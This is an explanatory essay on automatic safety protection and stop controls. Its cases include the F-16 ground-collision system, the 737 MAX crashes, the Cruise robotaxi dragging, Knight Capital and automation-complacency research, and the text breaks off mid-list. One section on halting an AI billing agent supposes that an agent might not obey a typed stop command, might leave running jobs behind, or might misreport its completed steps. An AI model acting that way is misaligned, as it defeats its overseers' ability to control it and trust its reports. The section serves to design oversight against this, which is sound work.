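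Proving that a baseline controller is safe can be hard. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks made during operation, so designers can use a more capable baseline controller that they could not have verified in advance. Safety then depends more on the checks, which must finish in time.

Simplex also needs a rule that a computer can evaluate. A computer can check "stay 6 metres from obstacles" if the sensors detect the obstacles, but it can't check whether an AI agent that handles customers' complaints is following "do not mislead anyone". The guarantee also fails if the decision module and the advanced controller rely on the same faulty sensor.

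### Pulling an aircraft away from the ground

One of the clearest successes of automatic protection comes from the US Air Force. Its F-16 pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they have lost consciousness, become disoriented or fixed their attention on a target. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such accidents.

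Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes Burns, whose team worked on the automatic system, as saying that six different warning systems had not changed the F-16's accident rate per flight hour. A warning cannot help an unconscious pilot, and the systems also tended to warn too early, which annoyed pilots so much that they ignored them or switched them off.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if an escape manoeuvre began now, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. When the predicted escape would only just clear the ground, the system takes control without waiting for the pilot, rolls the wings level and pulls up. Air Combat Command describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in a steep dive, with less than four seconds to live. The system rolled his F-16 upright, pulled it into a climb at five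 times the force of gravity and levelled it off.

Its designers were unusually strict about nuisance activations, in which the system takes control from a pilot who is flying low on purpose. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* ranks preventing nuisances above recovering the aircraft. Pilots may switch off a system that interrupts them needlessly, and it then can't protect them. The designers used a recovery system that pilots activated themselves to help develop their criteria for a nuisance. According to Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe*, later changes adjusted the predicted trajectories, recovery manoeuvres and altitude buffers to cover more situations and cause fewer nuisances.

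Waiting until the last moment makes this possible. A competent pilot who is flying low deliberately will almost always have turned away by then, so the few remaining cases are mostly real emergencies. Waiting also leaves little margin for error, so the system needs an accurate map and an accurate prediction of how the aircraft will respond.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014, and claims that the system can prevent 98% of these accidents. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 aircraft and 13 pilots saved. Both organisations helped develop the system, and a count of saves leaves out any crashes it failed to prevent. Still, this evidence is more direct than the evidence for most safety measures, because it is hard to see how a pilot who was unconscious four seconds from the ground would otherwise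 have survived.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software pushed the nose down repeatedly because one sensor gave false readings.

Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than the previous 737 and mounted them higher and further forward. According to a review by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2020), this made the control column feel lighter than the regulations allow in some unusual conditions, such as close to a stall. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to address this. When the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) became too high in manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. MCAS was more a handling aid than a protection layer, but like a protection layer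 it consisted of a sensor, a threshold and one simple action.

According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, MCAS as originally designed could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees and worked only at higher speeds. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised its limit to 2.5 degrees. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. A Boeing engineer had asked in December 2015 whether this made it vulnerable to a single sensor failure. In June 2016 another employee wrongly assured a colleague that MCAS would shut down immediately if the sensor was faulty.

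Boeing already had a safer version of MCAS on its KC-46 military tanker. That version used at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser once per activation, with limited power. Pilots could switch it off by pulling back on the control column.

#### The pilot as the missing layer

Boeing accepted a weaker design on the airliner because it counted on the pilots. According to NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing assumed, in line with FAA guidance, that pilots would readily recognise unintended stabiliser movement, immediately correct it, and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. On that basis Boeing classed an unwanted activation as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", a rating that did not require a second sensor.

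Boeing had checked the assumptions in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. It did not simulate the sensor failure that would cause the movement, so the test pilots never faced the other warnings that such a failure sets off. Even so, the House Transportation Committee learned from Boeing's files that, while pilots typically reacted in about four seconds, one pilot in a 2012 test took more than ten seconds and found the situation catastrophic. Boeing didn't tell the FAA or the airlines about that result. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that the official guidance assumed a response within three seconds.

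The pilots who would have to respond did not know that MCAS existed. On the morning Boeing's managers approved the more powerful version, the company asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the flight manual and training material. An FAA official who had not heard about the redesign agreed. The committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot who made the request had heard about the redesign.

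#### The two flights

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a left sensor that read about 20 degrees too high. Somebody had miscalibrated it during an earlier repair. As the nose lifted, the captain's control column began to shake, warning of an imminent stall, and his speed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew brought it back up with the trim switches, but this reset MCAS, which pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

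This happened more than 20 times over six minutes. According to SINTEF (2020), a Norwegian research institute, the force needed on the control column reached 103 pounds. About 54 seconds before the end, the captain handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter. The aircraft hit the sea, and all 189 people on board died.

A different crew had met the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. They noticed the automatic movement, switched off the stabiliser's electric motor and flew to their destination by hand. After the accident, the FAA took this to mean that an average crew could cope, and issued an emergency directive telling pilots how to recognise the problem and which switches to use. The fleet kept flying while Boeing worked on the software, so pilots were again the main safeguard.

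Shortly after take-off on 10 March 2019, the left sensor of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to 59 degrees above the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds, then pushed it down again after the captain had partly corrected it. The crew discussed the cutout switches, and the flight data suggest they used them. But the aircraft was still out of trim, so they had to keep pulling on the column. The data also suggest that somebody had switched the motor back on by about half a minute before impact. MCAS activated once more, and the aircraft dived into the ground with 157 people on board.

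In terms of layer-of-protection analysis, the pilots were the only layer between a failed sensor and a crash. The sensor's failure also weakened that layer by setting off many misleading warnings in the cockpit, yet Boeing had treated the pilots' response as independent of the failure. MCAS was one of several causes. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) notes that Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors. Poor maintenance and crew coordination played a part, but a safe design has to tolerate both.

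#### What Boeing changed

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019 and approved its return in November 2020, after Boeing had changed the design:

| Fault in the original | Change |
|---|---|
| MCAS trusted one sensor | It compares both, and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| It activated again each time the pilot corrected it | It activates once, until the angle of attack falls back to normal |
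| Repeated commands could overpower the pilots | A limit leaves enough control to fly the aircraft with the column alone |
| The alert for disagreeing sensors worked only with an optional display | The alert works on every MAX |

The FAA also required that safe flight after any foreseeable stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the crew performs a procedure. The review then found another extremely unlikely fault, in which the flight computer could move the stabiliser and the pilots would have had to react in time. Boeing added a monitor that compares the two flight computers and stops erroneous commands.

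### Missed and false activations

Protection can fail by staying idle in an emergency or by acting when there is none. Designers can usually make one error rarer at the expense of the other. Suppose that each channel of a shutdown system misses one real demand in 100 and gives one false signal every ten years, with no common causes. The results depend on how many channels must agree before the system acts:

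| Rule for acting | Missed demands | False activations |
|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 1 in 100 | Once in 10 years |
| Either of two channels | 1 in 10,000 | Once in 5 years |
| Both of two channels | About 1 in 50 | Rare |
| Any two of three channels | About 3 in 10,000 | Rare |

The repaired MCAS acts only when both channels agree, so a sensor failure will sometimes make it unavailable. This is tolerable because the aircraft rarely enters the conditions where MCAS matters. Designers of a chemical plant would often require agreement from two out of three channels instead, because a false shutdown interrupts production. *PDS method* (Lundteigen, 2007) describes a Norwegian technique that calculates both this lost production and the chance that the protection fails. Redundancy can also serve a different purpose, which is to keep a system running after a fault.

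Automatic emergency braking detects an obstacle and brakes if the driver hasn't, but a false activation can cause a crash. Real emergencies are rare, so even a good detector can produce many false alarms. Suppose that in 100,000 miles a car meets one real emergency and a hundred harmless scenes that resemble one, such as a metal sign beyond a bend. A system that brakes in 95% of emergencies and 1% of the harmless scenes will make slightly more false stops than real ones. Requiring stronger evidence before braking might cut the false stops to one in a million miles, but the system might respond to only 80% of emergencies.

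Automatic emergency braking seems to prevent many crashes in practice. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025) describes research by the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and the US regulator pool data on 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes. MITRE's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* gives the reduction in rear-end crashes as 46% for cars from model years 2015–2017 and 52% for 2021–2023. The reduction in frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and others outside a vehicle was only 9%. These figures are observational, and people who buy cars with the feature may differ from those who don't. The rear-end figures also cover only crashes in which the equipped car hit the vehicle ahead, so they don't measure how often a needless stop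 gets it hit from behind.

The second risk, false braking, is real. The Brake Report's *NHTSA Expands Probe Into Daimler Trucks Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (October 2025) described 347 reports concerning trucks from model years 2017 to 2022, with 24 crashes, 13 injuries and one death linked to false braking. An investigation does not establish a defect, and without the number of miles driven, nobody can calculate a rate from the reports. But trucks with one supplier's braking system had lower claim rates than trucks with another's, so false braking is not simply a fixed consequence of automatic protection.

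Regulators also have to work out which function braked. Tesla drivers complained for years about "phantom braking", but according to The Brake Report's *NHTSA Closes Tesla Phantom Braking Probe*, the complaints centred on Autopilot and similar driving features misreading the road. Emergency braking is a separate function that runs whether or not those features are on. Counting the complaints against emergency braking would make it look worse than it is and might lead a regulator to weaken the wrong system.

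NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) confirms a rule that makes emergency braking, including braking for pedestrians, compulsory on all new light vehicles in the United States. Carmakers objected that the standard would cause more false braking (Boigon, 2024, *Automakers say new automatic emergency braking standard will cause more false positives*). They have an interest in a looser rule, but the mechanism they describe is plausible, because a system that must react sooner and to more obstacles has less evidence each time it decides to brake. Better sensors can help reduce both missed obstacles and false braking, whereas a stricter threshold only reduces one by increasing the other.

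## Failing safely: backup systems, safe states and stopping

Designers give reactors an automatic shutdown and cars an emergency brake because they assume that stopping makes things safer. This is usually true for a metro train. On many trains, air pressure or electric power holds the brakes off, so a burst pipe or a cut cable makes the train stop. The signals keep other trains away from it. Engineers call such a system fail-safe because its failures lead to a safe state.

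An aircraft cannot stop in flight. If a flight computer fails at 10,000 metres, the aircraft must keep flying until it reaches a runway, which may take an hour. Designers therefore make essential functions fail-operational, meaning they keep working after a fault. A fail-degraded system also keeps working, but less well. For example, a twin-engine airliner that loses an engine flies lower and slower to the nearest suitable airport.

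*A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) found that research on automated driving widely used terms such as "fail-operational" without defining them, and sometimes ambiguously. A supplier who calls a steering system fail-operational might mean that it steers as well after a fault as before, or only that it can still get the car to the kerb. The carmaker needs to know which the supplier means and how long the system can keep working after the fault.

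The same machine can also move from one category to another. If a metro train catches fire in a tunnel, it should often continue to the next station, where passengers can get out. A driverless car can stop, but stopping from motorway speed takes several seconds, during which it still has to steer and brake properly.

### Keeping a car under control after a fault

In an ordinary car, the driver is part of the backup. If the power steering fails, a mechanical linkage still lets the driver turn the wheels with more effort. A robotaxi with nobody in the driver's seat needs a machine as the backup instead. It may have two brake controllers, two motors on the steering rack, two batteries on separate circuits, and a second computer that can't complete a normal journey but can bring the car to a stop.

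The backup is much more valuable if the car stops soon after the first fault. Suppose that each of two steering motors fails at random once in 10,000 hours, and that either can steer the car alone. One of the two will fail about once in 5,000 hours. If the car then needs a minute to park, the chance that the other motor fails during that minute is 1 in 600,000:

5,000 hours × 600,000 = one loss of steering in 3 billion hours

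If the car instead finishes a ten-hour shift on the remaining motor, the chance of a second failure is 1 in 1,000, and the car loses its steering once in 5 million hours, 600 times as often. Both figures assume that the car detects the first fault at once, and they exclude common-cause failures, which would probably cause most losses of steering in practice.

If the car has to keep moving for a while, it can enter a degraded mode with lower limits. If a fault halves its braking rate, for example, it needs twice the distance to stop from the same speed. Reducing its top speed from 30 mph to about 21 mph restores the original stopping distance, because that distance is proportional to the square of the speed. A car that loses a long-range sensor also has to slow down, so that it can stop within the range of its remaining sensors.

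### Choosing where to stop

A driverless car that cannot continue its journey performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, which ends in a minimal risk condition such as being parked off the road. The car must first detect the fault. Its computers regularly send each other signals to confirm that they are running, and software compares readings from different sensors. If the cameras show traffic where a laser scanner detects none, at least one of them is wrong.

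The software then works out what the car can still do and selects a stopping place that it can reach.

| Where the car stops | What must still work | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| In its lane | Brakes, and enough steering to stay in the lane | Another vehicle hits it from behind, or it blocks an ambulance |
| On the shoulder or at the kerb | Brakes, steering and a view of the lanes it must cross | It hits somebody on the way |
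| In a car park or side street | Nearly everything, perhaps for several minutes | A second fault occurs before it arrives |

Once it has stopped, the car turns on its hazard lights and contacts the company's remote staff, who can talk to passengers or send a crew.

The best choice depends on the road as well as the fault. Stopping in lane may be reasonable on a quiet street with a 25 mph limit but very dangerous just beyond the crest of a motorway hill. The best choice also depends on how many cars stop at once. A blackout in San Francisco, for example, left many robotaxis stalled in the streets. The name "minimal risk condition" is misleading because, as Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, SAE's definition requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, not the least risky option available.

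### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On the night of 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi in the next lane. The driver fled. The robotaxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), and had nobody on board. It hit her, ran over her and stopped with her underneath. Then it started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

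Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what the company had told regulators. Cruise (2024) made both reports public, with parts of Exponent's blacked out. Together with Koopman's reconstruction, they give this sequence:

| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph, and its software registers a side impact |
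| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It begins to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff in Arizona connect to the car, which is already moving |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel rotation puts the car into a degraded state that makes it stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

Cruise's software selected a response according to the type of collision. After a frontal collision, the car should have made an emergency stop. The software treated a side collision as less severe and made the car move to the outermost lane. It located the impact using the last tracked positions of nearby objects. The pedestrian was so close to the front bumper that the laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car. A side camera captured her feet and lower legs from the collision until the car's final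 stop, but the software never identified them as part of a person.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the dragging. Like the school-bus violations, it happened while the components worked as designed. A check on wheel rotation, which did not depend on the software recognising a person, ended the dragging. Without that check, the car might have dragged the woman for up to 100 feet.

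Koopman argues that after a collision, a car should not move until it has located every vulnerable road user, including anyone who may be underneath it. He thinks it should wait for remote staff. In this case they connected within five seconds and could see and hear much of what had happened, although their video was slightly delayed. Koopman also suggests, without direct evidence, that criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic encouraged Cruise to get its cars out of the way quickly.

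Most collisions leave nobody under the car, and waiting in the road can cause a second crash. But the speed limit on this street was 25 mph, so a short wait would have added little danger, whereas moving with a person underneath was almost certain to injure her further. On a freeway, the risks of waiting and moving are closer, and a remote worker who takes a minute to answer would be much less useful.

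Cruise's cars would pull over after many collisions and stay still after others, according to the company's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*. Cruise recalled the collision-detection software on 950 vehicles. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Improperly Respond After a Crash* (2023) describes the defect as a tendency to pull over when this could increase the risk of injury or cause another crash.

In its recall filing, Cruise estimated that the subsystem could contribute to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven a little over five million miles. If such events occur at random, the chance of at least one in five million miles is between about 5% and 39%, so Cruise could easily have driven that far without discovering the problem.

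#### What regulators learned

The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023, accusing the company of not disclosing that the car had moved again and dragged the pedestrian. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October. In the meetings, Cruise's representatives played the full video, or tried to, and waited for questions instead of explaining what it showed. In three of the meetings, a bad internet connection probably prevented officials from seeing the video clearly.

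Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators, among other things, but did not find that anyone had intended to mislead them. The firm was working for Cruise and GM and did not interview the regulators. The legal scholar Smith (2024) noted that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions. NHTSA reached its own settlement with Cruise over incomplete crash reports, and said in its announcement that two of them had left out the dragging.

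These omissions affected safety as well as the company's reputation. A regulator who hears only that a robotaxi braked and hit somebody thrown into its path has little reason to examine what the car does after a collision. Meanwhile, Cruise kept its other cars on the road with the same software.

### When the machine takes over from the pilot

Emergency autoland reverses the usual arrangement by making the machine the backup for the pilot. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, introduced its Autoland system in 2019 for small aircraft that often fly with a single pilot. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start itself if the pilot appears to be incapacitated. It selects an airport based on factors such as weather, remaining fuel and runway length, then flies there, broadcasts its planned actions by radio, lands and brakes to a stop. A pilot who recovers can switch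 it off. According to King Air Magazine, more than 1,700 aircraft now have the system.

Garmin Autoland's first real use came on 20 December 2025, in a twin-engine Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers. Thurber, in *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation*, quotes the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, as saying the aircraft suddenly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. At that height, people without extra oxygen can lose the ability to think clearly within minutes, often without noticing.

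Autoland activated automatically. According to FLYING, both pilots were conscious, and after some initial confusion they chose to monitor it instead of switching it off, because flying conditions were complex. The aircraft landed safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. The system had wrongly broadcast that the crew was incapacitated, as AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* explains, and air traffic controllers could not easily check this. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system* (2025) quotes the FAA saying that the pilot had lost communication with controllers.

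The activation was strictly speaking false, because the pilots could still fly. But a sudden loss of pressure is good reason to suspect that they might soon be unable to, and a needless activation does little harm if they can cancel it, while a missed one could kill everyone on board. The designers of the F-16's ground-avoidance system had to be stricter about needless activations, because its pilots often fly low on purpose.

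The landing shows that Autoland can work outside a test, but it is almost no evidence of how often it would, because even a system that worked only one time in twenty could succeed on its first attempt. Certification tests are better evidence of reliability. The published account of the crew's reasoning comes from the operator, and shortly after the flight AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes* reported that the NTSB was still deciding whether the event met its criteria for an investigation.

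### Stopping at machine speed

The King Air's crew had several minutes to consider whether to intervene, but trading software can build up a dangerous position in seconds. The standard example is Knight Capital, a US broker that lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012. The account below comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

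Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In July 2012 it installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers. A technician missed the eighth, which still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a marker that had once activated this function, so the old function ran when orders with the marker reached the eighth server.

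The function had counted the shares traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the code and did not retest the function. Without its counter, the function kept sending orders. The router made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it would have to buy back.

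Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent 97 automatic emails that referred to an error in the router, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When trading began, senior staff saw a large position growing in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit was not connected to the router, so exceeding it did not block any orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limits or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

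A person could not have enforced that limit anyway. The unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion over 2,700 seconds, or roughly $2.5 million a second, so if they grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million within the first second.

Faster human action could still have saved a great deal of money. But Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect the router, and staff tried to find the fault while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function on those servers too and made the problem worse.

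#### Limits on a firm and halts for a market

A pre-trade limit checks each order before it leaves the firm. Software can reject an order if its price or size is abnormal, if it duplicates another, or if it would make the firm's total exposure too large. That total needs to include orders sent but not yet filled, which Knight's position limits left out. The SEC also suggested comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. With 212 orders coming in and millions going out, even a crude version of this check would have caught the fault. An SEC rule already required brokers to have pre-trade controls. Knight did shut down some of its other trading strategies automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

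A kill function blocks all new orders from a program or a whole firm and usually cancels those still waiting. It prevents the firm's position from growing but does not remove it. If Knight had stopped after five minutes, it would still have had to sell the shares it had bought by then, at whatever price it could get.

Exchanges can also halt trading for everyone. IEX's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers (Part 1)* (2020) traces the American market-wide circuit breakers to the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index fell 22.6%. The halts are meant to give traders time to take in information. According to MarketBeat, a fall of 7% in a major index stops trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13% does so again, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. These halts would not have stopped Knight, which was buying some shares and selling others without moving the whole market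 that far.

Critics worry that trading halts create a magnet effect, in which traders who fear being unable to sell may rush to do so as prices approach the threshold. The halt would then bring forward the fall it was meant to slow. The American circuit breakers halted trading four times in March 2020, which gave researchers a chance to look for this effect.

Market-wide trading halts have had mixed results. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* finds that shares became more volatile and more expensive to trade immediately after the market reopened. But trading volume rose, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest, so the study concludes that the halts helped stabilise the market. WFE, the exchanges' own industry body, also reports that selling pressure eased after the halts and that traders held back from aggressive trading just before them,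 the opposite of a magnet effect.

The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy, however, observed that prices fell faster as they neared the threshold. The circuit breaker may not have caused this, because a market in a panic may fall faster and faster without one. The New York Stock Exchange reported that prices steadied near the 7% mark on three of the four days. On the remaining day, they later fell almost twice as far.

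China had a much worse experience in January 2016. Its rule stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% move and for the rest of the day after a 7% move. Within four trading days the market had hit both limits twice, and the authorities suspended the rule. With only two percentage points between the limits, anyone who still wanted to sell after the first halt had good reason to rush. The American limits are further apart, which may help explain why traders behaved differently, although the two crises also differed in other ways. The evidence modestly supports setting the limits well apart, but it comes from a handful of days.

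### What a stop control needs

Knight could have cut its router off from the market, but its experience shows that being able to stop a system is not enough unless someone has planned the stop in advance. AI agents need the same planning. Suppose a company uses an agent to move 10,000 customers from an old billing system to a new one. For each customer, the agent copies the record, cancels the old payment arrangement, sets up a new one and sends an email. Partway through, an employee notices that some of the amounts are wrong.

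The employee needs the authority to stop the agent without first finding a manager. The employee also needs protection from blame if the amounts turn out to be right, because people who expect to be reprimanded for an unnecessary stop will wait for more proof. Where waiting would do too much harm, the company can let software stop the agent automatically, as a pre-trade limit blocks an order.

Stopping the agent also requires a clear trigger. For example, the rule might be to halt it if the new bills differ from the old ones by more than 2% in total, or if it tries to open a system that the task does not require. A vaguer rule, such as "stop it if something looks wrong", leaves the employee to argue with colleagues while the agent continues. Knight's staff could see their position growing but had no agreed point at which to disconnect.

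The command to stop must not depend on the part that has failed. If an employee types "stop" into a chat with an AI agent, the command works only if the agent reads the message, interprets it correctly and complies. Cancelling the agent's passwords is more reliable, as is blocking its connection at a separate gateway whose settings the agent has no permission to change. Either measure must also cover any other agents or scheduled jobs that the agent started, since these may continue after it has stopped.

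Finally, the system needs a safe state to stop in. If the agent halts between cancelling a customer's old payment arrangement and creating the new one, the company doesn't bill that customer at all. If it later restarts from the beginning, it may bill others twice. Builders of industrial machines distinguish between cutting the power immediately and a controlled stop, in which the motors keep their power long enough to brake. In a controlled stop, the billing agent would finish updating the current customer and then halt. That is better if the fault does harm slowly, but if the agent is sending private data to strangers, the employee should cut it off at once and repair the half-finished work later.

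Designers can make either kind of stop less harmful. A database can treat several changes as one transaction, so that an interruption cancels all of them instead of leaving some in place. This does not work for an email or a payment that has already gone out, so the agent should send these only after the other steps have succeeded. Separate software should record each completed step, because the agent's own report may be wrong. The company can test these measures by halting the agent at random points in a test copy of the system and checking the state of the accounts.

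Restarting also needs care. The Cruise car began moving again a twentieth of a second after it stopped, when its system had the pedestrian's location wrong. Before the billing agent resumes, someone should compare the record of completed steps with both billing systems and correct any account that the halt left unfinished.

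## Watching a system that usually works

A stop control helps only if somebody notices in time that the system needs stopping. The person monitoring it has to check the road, a gauge or an agent's latest command, compare what she sees with what she expected, notice any difference and decide whether to intervene. This is harder than it sounds because she may have to wait to see what the system will do. A driver who sees brake lights ahead brakes at once if he is driving by hand. If the car is driving, he waits to see whether it will brake, and by the time it clearly hasn't, he has lost a second or two.

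The length of each look away from the road can matter more than the total time spent looking away. Suppose a hazard becomes visible four seconds before a collision, and the driver must see it at least two seconds before the collision to avoid it. If she alternates two seconds looking down with two seconds looking up, she will always see it in time. If she alternates five seconds down with five seconds up, she still watches the road half the time, but she will see the hazard too late whenever it appears in the first three seconds of a downward look, which is 30% of the time.

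### Why people miss rare failures

Vigilance is the ability to keep paying attention to something that rarely changes. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth measured it in the 1940s, after the air force became concerned that radar operators were missing submarines. His volunteers watched a pointer move round a dial in regular steps for two hours and pressed a key when it occasionally made a double jump. Although they were trying to pay attention and had nothing else to do, they missed roughly a sixth of the double jumps in the first half hour and a quarter after that.

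Automation complacency means checking a system too little because it has usually worked. Most people who monitor automated systems have something else to do, and their attention tends to go where it is rewarded. If a car needs its driver to intervene once in 50 hours and he checks the road every five seconds, he makes 36,000 checks for each intervention. If engineers make the car a hundred times more reliable, he makes 3.6 million. His phone offers something new at almost every glance.

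In a 1993 flight simulation by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and occasionally missed a fault. Participants caught about a third of these misses when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it alternated between high and low. People whose only task was to monitor the gauges did well in either case, so the problem was how the others divided their attention.

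Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that researchers were too quick to attribute missed failures to complacency. Someone watching several things should look least often at the one that rarely fails, and will then sometimes miss a failure even with a perfect strategy. To show complacency, an experimenter has to show that people checked less often than they should have, not just that they missed a failure. The distinction matters for blame, but a designer still can't rely on even a sensible person to catch every failure.

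### More automation and weaker rescues

Researchers have tested whether the problem gets worse as the machine does more. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, gave 56 engineering students a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a valve leaked or a sensor failed, the students had to find the cause, order the right repair and control the affected part by hand for a minute. Some had no help, while others had an aid that diagnosed the fault, one that also listed the right actions, or one that also carried them out after the student agreed. The aids improved performance and reduced workload. But after the aid broke down, students who had used the most automated version had trouble doing the job by hand.

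Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined 18 such experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis. They called the pattern they expected the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall further. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions from least to most automated, with manual control at the bottom, and then by performance, with ties where the original study had found no significant difference.

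They measured how well the two rankings agreed with Kendall's tau. Without ties, it is:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

An experiment with four conditions has six pairs. If the more automated condition did better in five of them and worse in one, tau is (5 − 1) ÷ 6 ≈ 0.67. A value of 1 means that more automation always went with a higher score, and −1 that it always went with a lower one. They then averaged the values across experiments:

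| Measure | Experiments | Mean tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Manual performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

So more automation went with better routine performance and worse performance when the automation failed. The figures measure how consistent the pattern was, not how large the effects were, so a tau of −0.34 could come from small losses or disastrous ones. The result for situation awareness is also fairly weak, since awareness fell in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two.

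The most practical finding is that people get worse at taking over when automation goes from only analysing the situation to also choosing or recommending an action. In the six experiments whose conditions spanned this change, the mean tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for manual performance after a breakdown. The proposed explanation is that people who choose actions themselves have to understand the situation, and they remember what they have worked out. If so, a designer who needs a person to be able to take over should leave that person some of the choices.

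The −0.90 is less reliable than it looks, because it appears to rest on only two of the six experiments, both by members of the same Berlin group. One is the life-support study, where the problem appeared with the aid that carried out the actions but not with the one that recommended them, which puts the boundary a stage later. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) supports the general idea. In that study, a computer found and identified targets, and people responded faster on a monitoring task when they kept the final decision to release the weapon than under full automation.

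Manzey and colleagues also describe a counterexample from an earlier experiment with the same kind of life-support task. People whose aid acted unless they vetoed it performed better manually after a breakdown than people whose aid only recommended actions. Those with the veto had spent more time checking the diagnoses. Automation frees time, so its effect depends partly on whether people spend that time on the system or on something else.

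### Do the results apply to experts?

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, and only three experiments used experts in realistic simulations. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubt that designers can learn much about complex workplaces from such results. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can deduce from laboratory averages. They prefer to study such workplaces directly and draw design principles from what they find.

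Jamieson and Skraaning tested the lumberjack effect in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Professional operators ran test procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear control room, helped by a computerised system at several degrees of automation. More automation did not make the operators worse at handling a failure, and their situation awareness improved on the researchers' measure. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model had little to offer designers of complex systems.

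Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied with five objections:

- A valve in the plant failed, while the automated assistant kept working. The model predicts trouble when the assistant itself fails.
- The awareness measure asked operators which readings mattered. An operator may know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether it is open.
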